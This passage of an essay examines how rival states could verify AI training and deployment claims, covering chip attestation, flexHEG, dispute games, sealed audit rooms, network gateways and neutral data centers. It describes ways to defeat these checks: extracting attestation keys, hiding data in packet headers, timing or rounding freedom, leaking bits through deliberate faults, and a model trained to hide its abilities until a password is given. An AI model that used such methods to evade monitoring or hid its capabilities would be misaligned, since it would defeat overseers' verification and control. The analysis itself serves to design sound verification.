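Their own device, built at Princeton, runs on an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, a 1970s design with only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the complete circuit from photographs and built a working replica out of separate transistors. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists can check every transistor on the chip. He and Glaser argue that the processor can also be trusted because it has little spare capacity for hidden functions, and because nobody in the 1970s could have planned a back door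 into a measuring device that did not yet exist. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes, less than a page of plain text.

The device sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a reference object in two to three minutes. In tests with radioactive sources standing in for warheads, it clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, over 150 measurements of each. Kütt and Glaser still had to show that a given 6502 is genuine, which matters because a manufacturer still makes the chip. They planned to compare chips with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, or to establish the chips' age. Both sides would also have to check the parts around the processor, including a ready-made high-voltage module and the chip that digitizes the detector's signal.

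### Proposals for AI hardware

Chips with confidential computing are already on the market. They protect code and data so that even the machine's owner cannot read them, and they can show an outsider which program is running. They do the latter through attestation, in which the chip hashes its software and signs the hash with a private key stored in its hardware. State A and State B could review a checking program together, load State A's secret data and receive a signed statement that exactly this program had run on the data.

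The arrangement depends on keeping the key secret. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that anyone who extracts the key can forge attestations. The manufacturer cannot patch a flaw in finished hardware, and researchers have published successful attacks on hardware of this kind, including physical ones. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the version in its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, yet a government could mount one on a machine in its own building. State B could send the chip a cryptographic query every few seconds to leave State A little time to tamper with it, but this works only if State A has not already copied the key.

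Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya doubts they would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. To trust Nvidia's hardware, China would have to believe that no American agency had ever obtained the company's keys or asked it to change the design.

With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the two states would not need to trust the AI chip. A separate guarantee processor would sit beside the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor what the chip does and apply the agreed rules. The guarantee processor could be much simpler than the AI chip, and the two states could control how the guarantee processor is made.

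Aarne and Petrie consider how rivals might trust such a processor. The rivals could adapt an existing security chip, but commercial designers work to tight deadlines and prepare for weaker attackers than a government. Publishing the design would help, though a subtle weakness could survive review. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They think the most suspicious states may insist on designing the processor together from scratch. Each side would have to justify every design choice, which would make it harder to slip in a choice with a hidden purpose. Representatives of each bloc would then watch the factory, lock its machines to the agreed design, and assign finished chips at random to testing laboratories and buyers.

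Supervising a chip while it is being made, instead of inspecting it once it is finished, is a serious answer to the problems that Harack and colleagues raise. But it would take years, and the enclosure may be harder to verify than the processor. Engineers can use mathematical proofs to check the logic of a small chip, but they have no comparable method for a box that is supposed to resist drills and probes.

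Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters" that rely more on guards than on chip design. These clusters could rerun parts of the training and analyze data from network cables. Guarding them jointly does much to address State A's concern, since a cluster with no outside connection has few ways to leak anything beyond its verdict. It does less for State B, because an altered chip gives the same wrong answer whether or not the cluster is guarded.

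| Proposal | What both sides would have to trust | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The AI chip, its key and its manufacturer | On sale in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips |
| flexHEG | A small processor, its enclosure and the factory | Design studies; the strongest versions need new hardware around the AI chip |
| Trusted clusters | The chips, and the people and sensors guarding them | Chips available; jointly secured clusters still to be built |

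In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around all the chip-based and cable-based methods until research had made substantial progress. Some of the testing they called for is now under way. Amodo reports that the startup Lucid Computing operates an adversarial testbed, with racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This is better than having a supplier test its own product, though the account comes from companies describing their own field. Such tests can expose weaknesses in the devices and software around the chips, but they cannot show that an H100 has no back door, because the red team cannot inspect every transistor either.

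### How simple the referee could be

Both sides would have to trust far less in a dispute game than in any of these proposals, because the machine that decides the dispute does not have to run the model. The calculation below is inferred from two published ideas, the hash tree and Teutsch and Reitwießner's method for settling a disputed matrix product.

After 37 rounds, the parties in the earlier example have narrowed their dispute to one operation. Say that it multiplies a 16,384 × 8,192 matrix of intermediate results by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of weights. The product has $2^{27}$ entries, about 134 million, and each entry is a sum of 8,192, or $2^{13}$, terms:

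$$c_{ij} = a_{i1}b_{1j} + a_{i2}b_{2j} + \dots + a_{i,8192}\,b_{8192,j}.$$

That makes $2^{40}$ multiplications, about a trillion, which would take a simple processor 35 years at a thousand per second. The parties can avoid this by continuing the game inside the product.

1. Each party has committed to its version of the product with a hash tree. They start at the root and reveal the two hashes below it, and the referee follows a branch on which they differ. After 27 rounds, they reach a single entry, $c_{ij}$.
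2. Each party commits to its running totals for that entry, $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{8192}$. They compare the total halfway through the sum, then halfway through the disputed half, and so on. After 13 rounds, they agree on one total, $s_{k-1}$, and disagree on the next, $s_k$.
3. The prover supplies the two numbers $a_{ik}$ and $b_{kj}$, with the hashes that connect them to the roots of the input matrices. The referee checks that both numbers come from the right positions, computes $s_{k-1} + a_{ik}b_{kj}$ and compares the result with the two versions of $s_k$.

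The last step takes one multiplication, one addition and about 55 hashes. By a rough estimate, a 6502 processor running at one million cycles per second would need 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to hash each block of data, so it could probably finish within a minute. The program would be roughly as long as the one in the Princeton device. The machine would handle three secret numbers and some hashes, so it would have little to leak, while the Princeton device has to store a secret radiation profile of a warhead.

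Imaging the chip would still not rule out altered dopants. But if State A agrees to reveal the three numbers, each side can repeat the check on its own computer and detect a false result from a rigged machine.

This simplicity lengthens the dispute from 37 rounds to 77. The extra rounds hardly matter if computers exchange the messages automatically, but if officials take a day to review each round, the dispute would last eleven weeks. Sending a hundred hashes at a time, as in TrueBit, would reduce the total to about 13 rounds.

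The parties also have to do more hashing. With 32-bit numbers, a tree with a leaf for every entry takes about 48 times as much hashing as a single hash of the whole matrix. Grouping the numbers in blocks of 1,024 would reduce this to about 5% more than a single hash. The referee would then have to read a 4-kilobyte block from each input matrix, so it would see about two thousand of State A's numbers instead of a few.

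Both parties must add the terms in the same order. RepOps enforces this, but it makes the computation somewhat slower. They must also agree whether to round once after each combined multiplication and addition or after each operation separately, because the results can differ in the last digit. Training also uses other operations, such as square roots and exponentials. The agreed program would have to break each of these into elementary steps, and every additional kind of step makes the referee's software longer and harder to check.

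None of this provides the second runner, which will need advanced chips. Its errors matter less than the referee's would, because the game exposes a false total from either side. But if it is rigged to match State A's total, the referee will have no dispute to decide. State B therefore has to trust the second runner to flag a false total, and State A has to trust it not to leak State A's secrets.

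The two states must also trust how the inputs were recorded, which still depends on something like the device on the network cables. Cankaya points out that such a device needs a sophisticated signal processor just to turn light in the fiber into bits, and that securing these processors takes years even when only one government has to trust them. Even if the referee has only a few thousand transistors, its evidence could come from a chip that neither side can inspect.

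## Splitting the referee's role between the two sides

If State A and State B each brought their own machine, they would not need a chip that both trust. Both machines would receive the same data and repeat the same calculation, and a result would count only if both machines produced it. State B could rely on its own hardware to catch a false record, and State A could watch everything that hardware sends out.

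Harack and colleagues propose a single data center that both sides have verified. The most detailed plan for separate machines is Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, which he calls a draft and asks specialists to check for mistakes. The system is supposed to fit existing data centers, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

### From the cable to the verdict

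Cankaya illustrates the design with a request to a chatbot. Applied to training, the same sequence would run as follows.

1. A tap copies the traffic on the cables into and out of State A's computers. A processor that State B relies on cuts the copy into slices and hashes each slice, without interpreting the contents.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fiber that splits in two, so both states receive them. State A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and can see whether the processor has sent anything else.
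3. State A keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which file or piece of work.
4. At any later time, State B picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room in State A's data center.
5. State A feeds the matching data into the room, where a splitter gives each state's machine the same copy.
6. Each machine checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and looks for violations of the agreement.
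7. The machines compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short message goes out to both states. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The message has to be short because State B's machine has had access to State A's secrets and could hide some of them in a longer one. If there are no problems, the message might only repeat the hashes that State B challenged; otherwise, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

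Neither state has to build a whole AI cluster from chips it trusts. Cankaya divides each machine into a small computer, which its owner must trust, and ordinary AI chips, which do the heavy calculation and don't have to be trusted by anyone. The small computer passes the inputs to the AI chips but withholds the output that State A claimed, so chips rigged by State A would not have the false result they needed to return. A state without a leading chip industry could therefore take part with chips bought abroad, although a rigged chip could still cause a false alarm by returning nonsense.

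### Why both sides can inspect glass

Apart from the enclosures, the only components both states have to inspect are the optical splitters and the one-way links. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes the simplest splitter as two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It contains no transistors or software. Because glass is transparent, an inspector with a microscope has a good chance of seeing any alteration, which is not true of an advanced chip.

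In a one-way link, the sender has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiver has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. State A can put splitters on both sides of the isolator and watch for light traveling the wrong way. If checking these parts means destroying them, Cankaya suggests making them easy to swap, so that either state could remove one at very short notice and take it to a laboratory.

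A splitter also passes on signals that nobody agreed to. State B's machine could send a correct hash while encoding a secret in the timing or wavelength of the light. State A would therefore run a relay that reads the incoming bits and sends them on with its own laser, on its own schedule. But State A could change the message inside the relay, so another splitter after the relay returns a copy to State B's machine, which compares it with what it sent.

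How State B's machine would report a change is less clear, because all its outgoing messages pass through State A's relay. State B would notice if the messages stopped. For other cases, Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open question.

### The gateway and what it records

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the tap in step 1. The paper's gateway device sits where a data center's internal network meets the outside world. State A owns the data center and could do undeclared work there, but the gateway is meant to make smuggling out the results infeasible.

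The gateway hashes the content of every packet, in both directions. Hashing does not cover the packet headers, which contain addresses, connection numbers and other fields that the sender can partly choose. State A could hide messages in those fields, so the gateway overwrites them. Some of the new values have to be unpredictable, because otherwise outsiders could hijack a connection, and neither state would let the other pick them. The two states therefore generate these values jointly. Each side's device chooses a random number and sends its hash to the other. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal the numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. The gateway also holds packets for about ten milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that State A cannot signal through their timing.

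The storage would be affordable. For 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity, State A would have to store up to 1.26 billion gigabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data center that size.

So far the gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Other engineers have built the main components separately, including devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. The paper's estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months seems plausible for a laboratory model. Securing such a device against a government's attacks would probably take far longer.

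Even a working gateway would leave one large gap. If the states tolerate small rounding differences when they rerun a chatbot's answers, State A has some freedom in choosing the words and could use it to hide data. The paper estimates that this would allow about a tenth of a bit per token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reproducibility would close the gap, so this design needs it as much as the dispute game does.

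### Monitoring a training run

The gateway paper concentrates on finished models that answer customers. During training, most traffic flows between State A's own machines, so a device on the outer cable captures what enters and leaves but not the steps in between. Taps on the internal network could record those steps. Cankaya expects they would have to sample the traffic because there is so much of it, and nobody yet knows how well optical splitters would work in practice at the internal network's speeds.

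Rerunning the work is also harder. *If you can't trust then verify*, a popular account of the design that Cankaya reviewed, says that under typical conditions an audit of training would occupy the entire data center while it repeated the run from the last checkpoint. In the discussion of his paper, Cankaya recommends starting with audits of finished models and relying on them until methods for auditing training are ready.

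A small machine could rerun single training steps if it had enough time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a budget of $100 million for 100,000 steps, or $1,000 a step. Their estimates imply a price of about $2 per GPU-hour, so each step would take about 500 GPU-hours. A machine with 72 GPUs would need about seven hours per step and could check some 1,250 steps a year. Checking 4,600 sampled steps would almost certainly catch a state that falsified 0.1% of its record, but it would take this machine nearly four years. With about 260 GPUs on each side, it would take one year. Two governments could easily afford this for a few models, but State A would have to commit to its training states during the run and be able to reproduce the ones that State B selects.

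Little of the equipment is ready. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is still building its pilot system. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo rates tap installation, physical security and the security of the rerun machines as "not on track" in its progress report, and attack tests on the reruns have not started.

The project also needs researchers from the other side. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people largely agreed on a first product that doesn't require trusting either side's chips. They also found that mainland China has essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties. American researchers can design State B's machine on paper, but China would be very unlikely to accept an American design as its own.

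### Two machines or three

Suppose that each machine gives a yes-or-no verdict and is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of the others. Under a two-of-two rule, a result counts only if both machines agree. The check stalls whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 1.98\%.$$

Both are wrong together, and so agree on a false verdict, in only 0.01% of cases.

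Under a two-of-three rule, a third party adds a machine and the majority decides. With yes-or-no verdicts there is always a majority, so the check never stalls. The majority is wrong if at least two machines are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

| Rule | Chance of a stall | Chance of a false verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0 | 1% |
| Two of two | 1.98% | 0.01% |
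| Two of three | 0 | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Cankaya recommends at least three machines, one of them from a third party. But he requires all of them to agree before anything leaves the room, as in the last row of the table. The extra machine makes a false verdict or a leak less likely, but a stall more likely. If each machine made errors on 1% of 1,000 daily checks, about 30 checks a day would stall, so real machines would have to be much more reliable than the ones in this example.

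Both states' machines may also give the same wrong answer because they share a flaw, such as a faulty software library. A shared flaw that causes both machines to err once in a thousand checks would raise the rate of false verdicts under two-of-two from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Cankaya therefore wants different suppliers and as little shared code as possible. That is difficult to combine with exact reproducibility, because the machines would have to differ in design and still round every number in the same way.

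### When the owners want different answers

These percentages apply to machines that fail by accident. The machines in the sealed room belong to governments with opposed interests, so their errors will not be independent when a verdict matters.

If State A falsifies its record, it can also program its own machine to approve everything. Then, even if State B's machine finds the false step, the check under two-of-two stalls almost every time, instead of in 2% of cases. State B can cause the same stall by programming its machine to reject an honest record. Each state can therefore block a true verdict, though neither can force a false one. Routine checks would go through, but checks that could expose a violation would end in deadlock.

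If State B trusts its own machine and knows that State A's machine approves everything, it can still infer from a stall that its own machine found a problem. State B could act on that, for example by leaving the agreement, but it could not prove the violation to anyone else. An outsider sees only that the two machines disagreed and that each government blames the other's machine.

Under a two-of-three rule, the third party's machine breaks the deadlock when the two states' machines return opposite verdicts, much as the chair does on an arbitration panel where each side has appointed one member. The chance of a false verdict is then that machine's error rate of 1%, more than thirty times the 0.03% in the table. State A would also need to compromise only one machine besides its own, by bribery or hacking.

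*If you can't trust then verify* suggests something similar, in which a neutral third party's computer judges the case after the first two disagree, or a team of people comes to examine the data. Either would work if both states trusted the third party, but that party would then be an ordinary referee. Both states would have to trust its computer, and using separate machines was supposed to make such joint trust unnecessary. The third party's computer would also be one more machine with access to State A's weights.

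### Shared keys

Cryptography can enforce either voting rule. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable scheme in 1979. The owner of a secret number draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each participant one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point reveals nothing about it, because a line through that point can cross the axis anywhere.

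Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around to 0 at a large prime. If the numbers wrap at 11, a secret of 7 and a slope of 4 give the three participants the shares 0, 4 and 8. The first share is 7 + 4 = 11, which wraps to 0, and each later share is 4 higher. The holders of 0 and 4 can see that the line rises by 4 per position. Going back one position from 0 gives −4, which wraps to 7, the secret.

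The states could split the key that signs verdicts so that a valid signature requires enough of them to take part. If $k$ out of $n$ holders have to act together, any $n-k+1$ of them can block a verdict. Blocking takes two holders under a two-of-three rule but only one under two-of-two, which gives every holder a veto.

This veto would also cover the software. In Cankaya's design, a machine can check that both states have signed a program before running it. There is some precedent for agreeing on code in a demonstration described by Lawfare. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organizations can inspect code together and then run it on private data from several of them. But all three wanted the demonstration to work, whereas State A could refuse to sign an update that closes a loophole it is using, and the machines would keep running the old program.

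Split keys might also help if State A claims to have lost the disputed data. State A could deposit an encrypted copy of its training record when it makes its commitments, and the states could divide the key. But if decryption requires State A's share, State A can still refuse to open the copy. If State B and a third party can decrypt it without State A, the weights are safe only as long as the third party never sides with State B. State A would probably not accept that risk for a leading model. Splitting the key also protects the data only in storage, since both machines need a readable copy to rerun the training.

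### What a deliberate fault gives away

Cankaya limits the number of faults because he counts each deliberate fault as leaking one bit, but that figure is too low if State B can see which check failed. Suppose there are 1,000 checks a day and State B's machine spoils one of them. The choice of which check to spoil can carry any of 1,000 different signals, or about 10 bits ($\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$). A 256-bit encryption key would then leak in 26 days instead of 256. Even with only one fault a month, the machine could choose among 30,000 checks and send about 15 bits.

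No realistic number of faults would leak a model's weights, which run to trillions of bits. But faults could leak shorter secrets, such as a key or the answer to a question about State A's training method. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter.

The limit on faults cannot be lower than the rate at which honest machines fail, and a cheating State A could exploit that. A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's paper objected that a cheat could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until the challenger learns to ignore them. Another suspected that the prover can influence the sampling rules and the fault limit enough to game them. Cankaya's design doesn't cover how faults are investigated, so he has no full answer to either objection.

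### Settling a disagreement with the one-step check

The dispute game could resolve many of these deadlocks. In the sealed room, State B's machine can be the missing second runner because it has State A's code and data and has already run the whole computation. Cankaya's design does not include a dispute game, but its two machines could play one whenever they disagree.

If the check covers one training step with 100,000 operations, the machines need 17 rounds to find the first operation on which they differ. If that operation is a matrix product of the size in the earlier example, they need another 40 rounds to narrow the dispute to a single multiplication and addition. After these 57 rounds, somebody has to do that calculation.

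If State A agrees to publish the three numbers involved, anyone can check the result. This publicly exposes any machine that gave a false result, so blocking a verdict now has consequences. It is better than a third vote because nobody has to trust a third party.

The drawback of splitting the role is a larger leak. State B's machine could start a false dispute at a place of its choice to obtain three particular numbers, or 96 bits at 32-bit precision. The choice of place could carry another 57 bits. State B would lose every such dispute, so it could not do this often.

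State A would also have to protect the hashes published with the numbers by mixing a secret random value into each number before hashing it. Otherwise, State B could try all of the about four billion possible values of a 32-bit number until one matched a neighboring hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the same danger for short texts, where a single code-breaking chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin could recover a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month.

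Alternatively, a very simple processor in the room could do the last calculation and output only which machine was wrong. That would reduce the leak to about one bit, but both states would have to trust the processor. It could be as simple as the 1970s chip in the Princeton warhead detector, which would make it much easier for both to trust than an AI chip.

The one-step check works only for disagreements about arithmetic. In Cankaya's design, the machines also judge whether a computation was allowed, possibly with the help of an AI model. If both run the same model in exactly the same way, the game can establish what the model's output should have been, but not whether that output was a sound judgment.

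A machine can also miss its deadline. Both machines would be in State A's building and probably run on its electricity, and Cankaya lists a secure power supply among the unsolved problems. State A could cut the power to State B's machine and win by default, or State B could program its machine to shut down, then accuse State A of cutting the power. Someone both states trust would have to go into the room and find out why the machine stopped.

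## How a neutral data center would check a claim

Harack and colleagues propose checking State A's record on machines in a neutral data center outside State A, where State A could not cut their power or block access to them. A third state or an international institution would run the center, and both sides would inspect and monitor it. No such center exists, but the two verification schemes that Harack and colleagues describe in most detail depend on one, and they call its feasibility a major crux for the future of AI verification.

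### From State A's data center to the result

The scheme uses two data centers, and both states inspect the hardware in each. State A trains its model in the first, on its own territory. The second, which is neutral, only checks the record.

1. During training, State A's machines produce commitments to the code, the data and the training states. Chips with confidential computing can do this, or separate devices on the network cables, or both in parallel. Both states receive the commitments.
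2. State A later sends the matching data to the neutral center in encrypted form.
3. The center's computers decrypt the data and check them against the commitments.
4. The computers run the tests that the two states have agreed on. To check a claim of one million training steps, they would rerun some of the steps. To check a rule about dangerous abilities, they would put test questions to the finished model.
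5. Both states receive the result and nothing else.
6. The center erases State A's data.

If the center has no outside connection, the data have to arrive by road or air. Harack and colleagues suggest delivering the encrypted data and the decryption keys separately, and encrypting each key so that only the machine that runs the test can read it. To rerun 4,600 sampled steps of a 405-billion-parameter model, the center needs a copy of the weights from just before each one. Each copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so the total is 3.7 million gigabytes, or nearly 190 drives of 20 terabytes each. The extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps would multiply this several times, but the drives would still fit in a truck.

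State A will want proof that its data has been erased, because deleting a file often leaves its contents on the drive. Cankaya describes a method in which a checking device fills all of a machine's memory with random data, which the machine cannot compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the machine returns them promptly, it has no room left for State A's data. The operators should disconnect the machine first, or it could fetch the pieces from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that the check takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred AI chips and hours for their solid-state drives. Amodo's experiments with the method are at an early stage, and it is unclear whether data could survive in parts of a drive that nobody can overwrite. State A could insist on shredding the drives, which would cost little compared with the value of the data on them.

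For now, a neutral center could also only expose a violation of a training limit, not prevent it, because State A would already have the model by the time the center had examined a complete training record. Checking during training would require constant deliveries and slow training down. Before training, the center could examine State A's plan and issue a license that unlocks its chips, but nobody has yet built a licensing system for AI chips that would withstand a government's attempts to bypass it.

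### Who reads the test code

Both states read the test program before it runs, and State A can refuse any test that would reveal too much. This review should cause little trouble for a claim about computation. The program reruns a training step and compares two hashes, so State B has no reason to hide any of it.

Tests of what a model can do are harder to agree on. State B will want to keep the questions secret, because State A could otherwise train the model to pass. Confidential computing would let State B hide the questions while State A reads the rest of the program, but State A would then worry about what the hidden part is for. A hidden test might check whether State A's code uses a particular training method, and even a yes or no would tell State B something. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$).

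Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth proposing tests until they find some that both accept, but the researchers admit they don't know where this would end. They would like to see public tests developed to check whether the hidden ones measure what they should. Public tests could expose a crude deception, but State B would know them too and could design its hidden tests to pass them.

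### The doors and the memory

A neutral institution would run the building, but both states would help guard it. In normal operation, nothing would go in or out unless both states agreed. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would monitor the hardware for tampering.

Either state might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device in the center without asking the other. Both would fear a physical attack that exposed their secrets: State A's weights and code, and State B's hidden tests. An honest State A would lose little by doing so, because it would still have the originals and both sides would still have the commitments, so the check could start again on new machines. The random-data method would be far too slow during a raid. If everything on the drives were kept encrypted, the state could destroy the key instead, which would be quicker.

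Unfortunately, this right also lets either state block the check. State A could wipe the machines just before they reach a false step in its record, and State B could wipe them just before they confirm that an honest record is accurate. A treaty could count a wipe as a refusal to cooperate unless there was a real attack, but somebody would then have to decide whether there had been one.

### Assessors who may report one bit

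Some violations are hard for software to find. State A could write training code that makes a model hide most of its abilities until a user enters a password. The model would look harmless in tests, but a person reading the code might notice the trick. Human assessors could also do the checking while automated tests are immature, or review cases that those tests flag.

Harack and colleagues outline a procedure in which the assessors work inside the neutral center. The two states vote electronically on which parts of the data, or which summary statistics, the assessors may see. For each judgment, the assessors report a single bit to both governments, indicating whether the material complies with the agreement. How the bit would leave the building is an open question. One suggested backup is a flag that both sides can watch from a distance.

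Letting outsiders read secret code has some precedent. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms, but the companies have a commercial reason to reassure governments, and a rival state does not.

Nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, so Harack and colleagues consider limits on what assessors do afterwards. A moderate version would ban them from working for any government or leading AI company for a number of years. In the extreme version, they would live and work for years in isolated places that State A has checked. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases, but that a state and its assessors might accept it to save an important agreement. To make the restrictions easier to bear, assessors could see the most sensitive material early in their term and spend the rest of it on less sensitive cases.

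A ban on certain jobs does not stop former assessors from talking, and they would be obvious targets for bribery. Assessors would also be of limited use for the largest files, since no one can read through a training dataset or billions of weights, though they could do more with short items such as code and plans. Because they can give only a one-bit verdict, State A can call them biased if it loses, and they are not allowed to respond by pointing to the line of code that decided the case. The verdict might persuade State B, which agreed to the procedure, but it would be less likely to persuade anyone else.

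### Why a third country, and what could go wrong there

Each state would prefer to have the center at home. If it were in State A, State B would fear that State A might tamper with the computation or steal the hidden tests. State A would fear that its model weights might be stolen if the center were in State B. Whichever state hosted it could also keep the hardware if the agreement collapsed. Foreign guards would not solve this, because the host could still storm the center and control which people and equipment get in, as a host country can with an embassy that has its own guards.

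A neutral host could seize the building too. Harack and colleagues reply that, apart from the secrets inside, a center used only for verification would give its host little or no diplomatic or military power. They also suggest several centers in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close its own. (The center's legal immunity and the export licenses for the data would need separate agreements.)

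Several centers would also make it harder to get away with a false record. Harack and colleagues illustrate this with two independent checks, one that a cheat can get past 20% of the time and another that it can get past 5% of the time. The cheat gets past both only 1% of the time. But more centers also make a leak more likely. Suppose that three centers hold State A's weights and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is then

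$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%.$$

It would make sense to use one center for ordinary checks and send the data to a second only if a state contests the result.

Cyberattacks and espionage are a more serious objection than seizure, because a center that holds several governments' secrets would attract the world's best attackers. Harack and colleagues cite RAND Corporation research finding that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. They acknowledge that there is no publicly known robust solution to a neutral center's security problems, and that letting two rivals inspect everything makes these problems harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's proposals likewise warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to run even jointly approved tests if a well-resourced government attacks them.

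The center would be small, serve no customers and hold each set of data only briefly. It could also operate without a network connection. These features would give an attacker fewer chances to break in, but a government might still succeed.

State B wants to know from a distance that nobody is opening the machines, so even an isolated center has to send out some signal. A video feed would show the room, but it could also carry stolen data. A power meter could leak data too, because a chip's power use, measured a thousand times a second, can reveal data that the chip is processing. Averages over longer periods should be safe. A fixed "all well" signal every minute would give away almost nothing, but State B would have to trust the device that sends it. A connected center would be easier to monitor, because the states could specify which signals may leave, but it would also be easier to attack.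 Resident inspectors from both sides might be a workable compromise, though they would add to the number of people who could smuggle something out.

### What it would take to build one

In 2025, Harack and colleagues thought construction could plausibly start immediately. They estimated that a crash program to verify a few important data centers might take about a year, and a more robust system with wider coverage one to three years. These estimates are hard to reconcile with their statement that it is not yet clear whether such a facility can be built at all. A first version might well be ready within a year or two, but State A would be unwise to send its best model there.

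So far, pilots have tested only parts of the idea. Baker and colleagues note that the demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran private tests with confidential computing, which a capable attacker could probably still break.

At the earlier figure of $1,000 per training step, the computing needed to rerun 4,600 steps would cost $4.6 million per model. Construction, guards and security testing would probably cost much more.

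Harack and colleagues also consider moving the training to neutral centers. The data would not have to travel, and a state that left the agreement would put its chips there at risk, which makes its promise to stay more credible. States could move their chips gradually and in step with each other. But moving training there would weaken the argument that the host gains no power, because a large share of two rivals' AI chips would be on its soil and well worth seizing.

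### Other places to run the same check

The sealed room that Cankaya proposes inside State A's data center might hold only three racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than a whole data center. State A's data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But every monitored data center would need its own room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak to State B. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard but would require a secure way to move the data. Cankaya does not choose between the two options.

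His design would also work inside a neutral center. If each state brought its own machine, neither would have to trust the center's chips, and State A would no longer control the power supply.

Baker and colleagues divide the work differently in their trusted clusters. State B supplies the chips, guards them and runs them in an inner room. People whom State A trusts control an outer room around it, where they block radio signals, possibly with a large metal cage, and stop anyone from carrying out a storage device. They also supervise the operators and check their screens. This lets State B trust the machine's results while State A controls what information leaves. Bribery could defeat the arrangement, but State A already runs that risk in its own data centers.

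Chips are a harder problem, because State B may want the same type of AI chip that State A used but distrust its manufacturer. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip on other hardware takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing. Instead, State A could convert its code to run on State B's chips, or State B could combine a few of the distrusted chips with processors and network parts from suppliers it trusts.

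| Site | Who controls it | Main weakness | Disputes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room in State A's data center | State A owns the building, and each side has its own machine | State A controls power and access | Frequent checks of samples, and models that State A will not let out of the country |
| Trusted cluster | State B runs the chips, and State A controls the exits | Other countries have little reason to believe State B's machines | Doubts that State B wants to settle for itself |
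| Neutral data center | A neutral institution, with both sides guarding the doors | The data have to travel, and the security problems are unsolved | Rare, serious disputes whose outcome other countries must accept, and tests that State B will not bring into State A |

A treaty could use more than one of these sites. Sealed rooms could handle the daily checks, and a case would go to the neutral center only if the machines in a room disagreed or one of them stopped working. With only a few such cases a year, the slow deliveries and the risk each one poses to State A's secrets would matter less. Even then, the dispute game could settle a disagreement about arithmetic without the data leaving the room. The neutral center would be more useful when State A refuses to publish the last three numbers, or when the dispute is about how a model behaves.

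## The legal status of verification computing in a third state

A neutral data center would need legal protection against the authorities of its host country. The police might search the building. A court might seize the machines to pay a creditor, or order the operators to hand over State A's data. The staff could face arrest, expulsion or a summons to testify about what they had seen. A developer that expected to lose could ask a local judge to stop the center from announcing its ruling.

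Governments have used three legal forms to protect foreign property or data in a host country. An international organization can hold premises under an agreement with the host, a state can hold premises abroad under a treaty of its own, or the host can pass a statute that applies foreign law to foreign customers' data. Nobody designed these forms for a computation that two rival states both want to monitor, so each would need changes.

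### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

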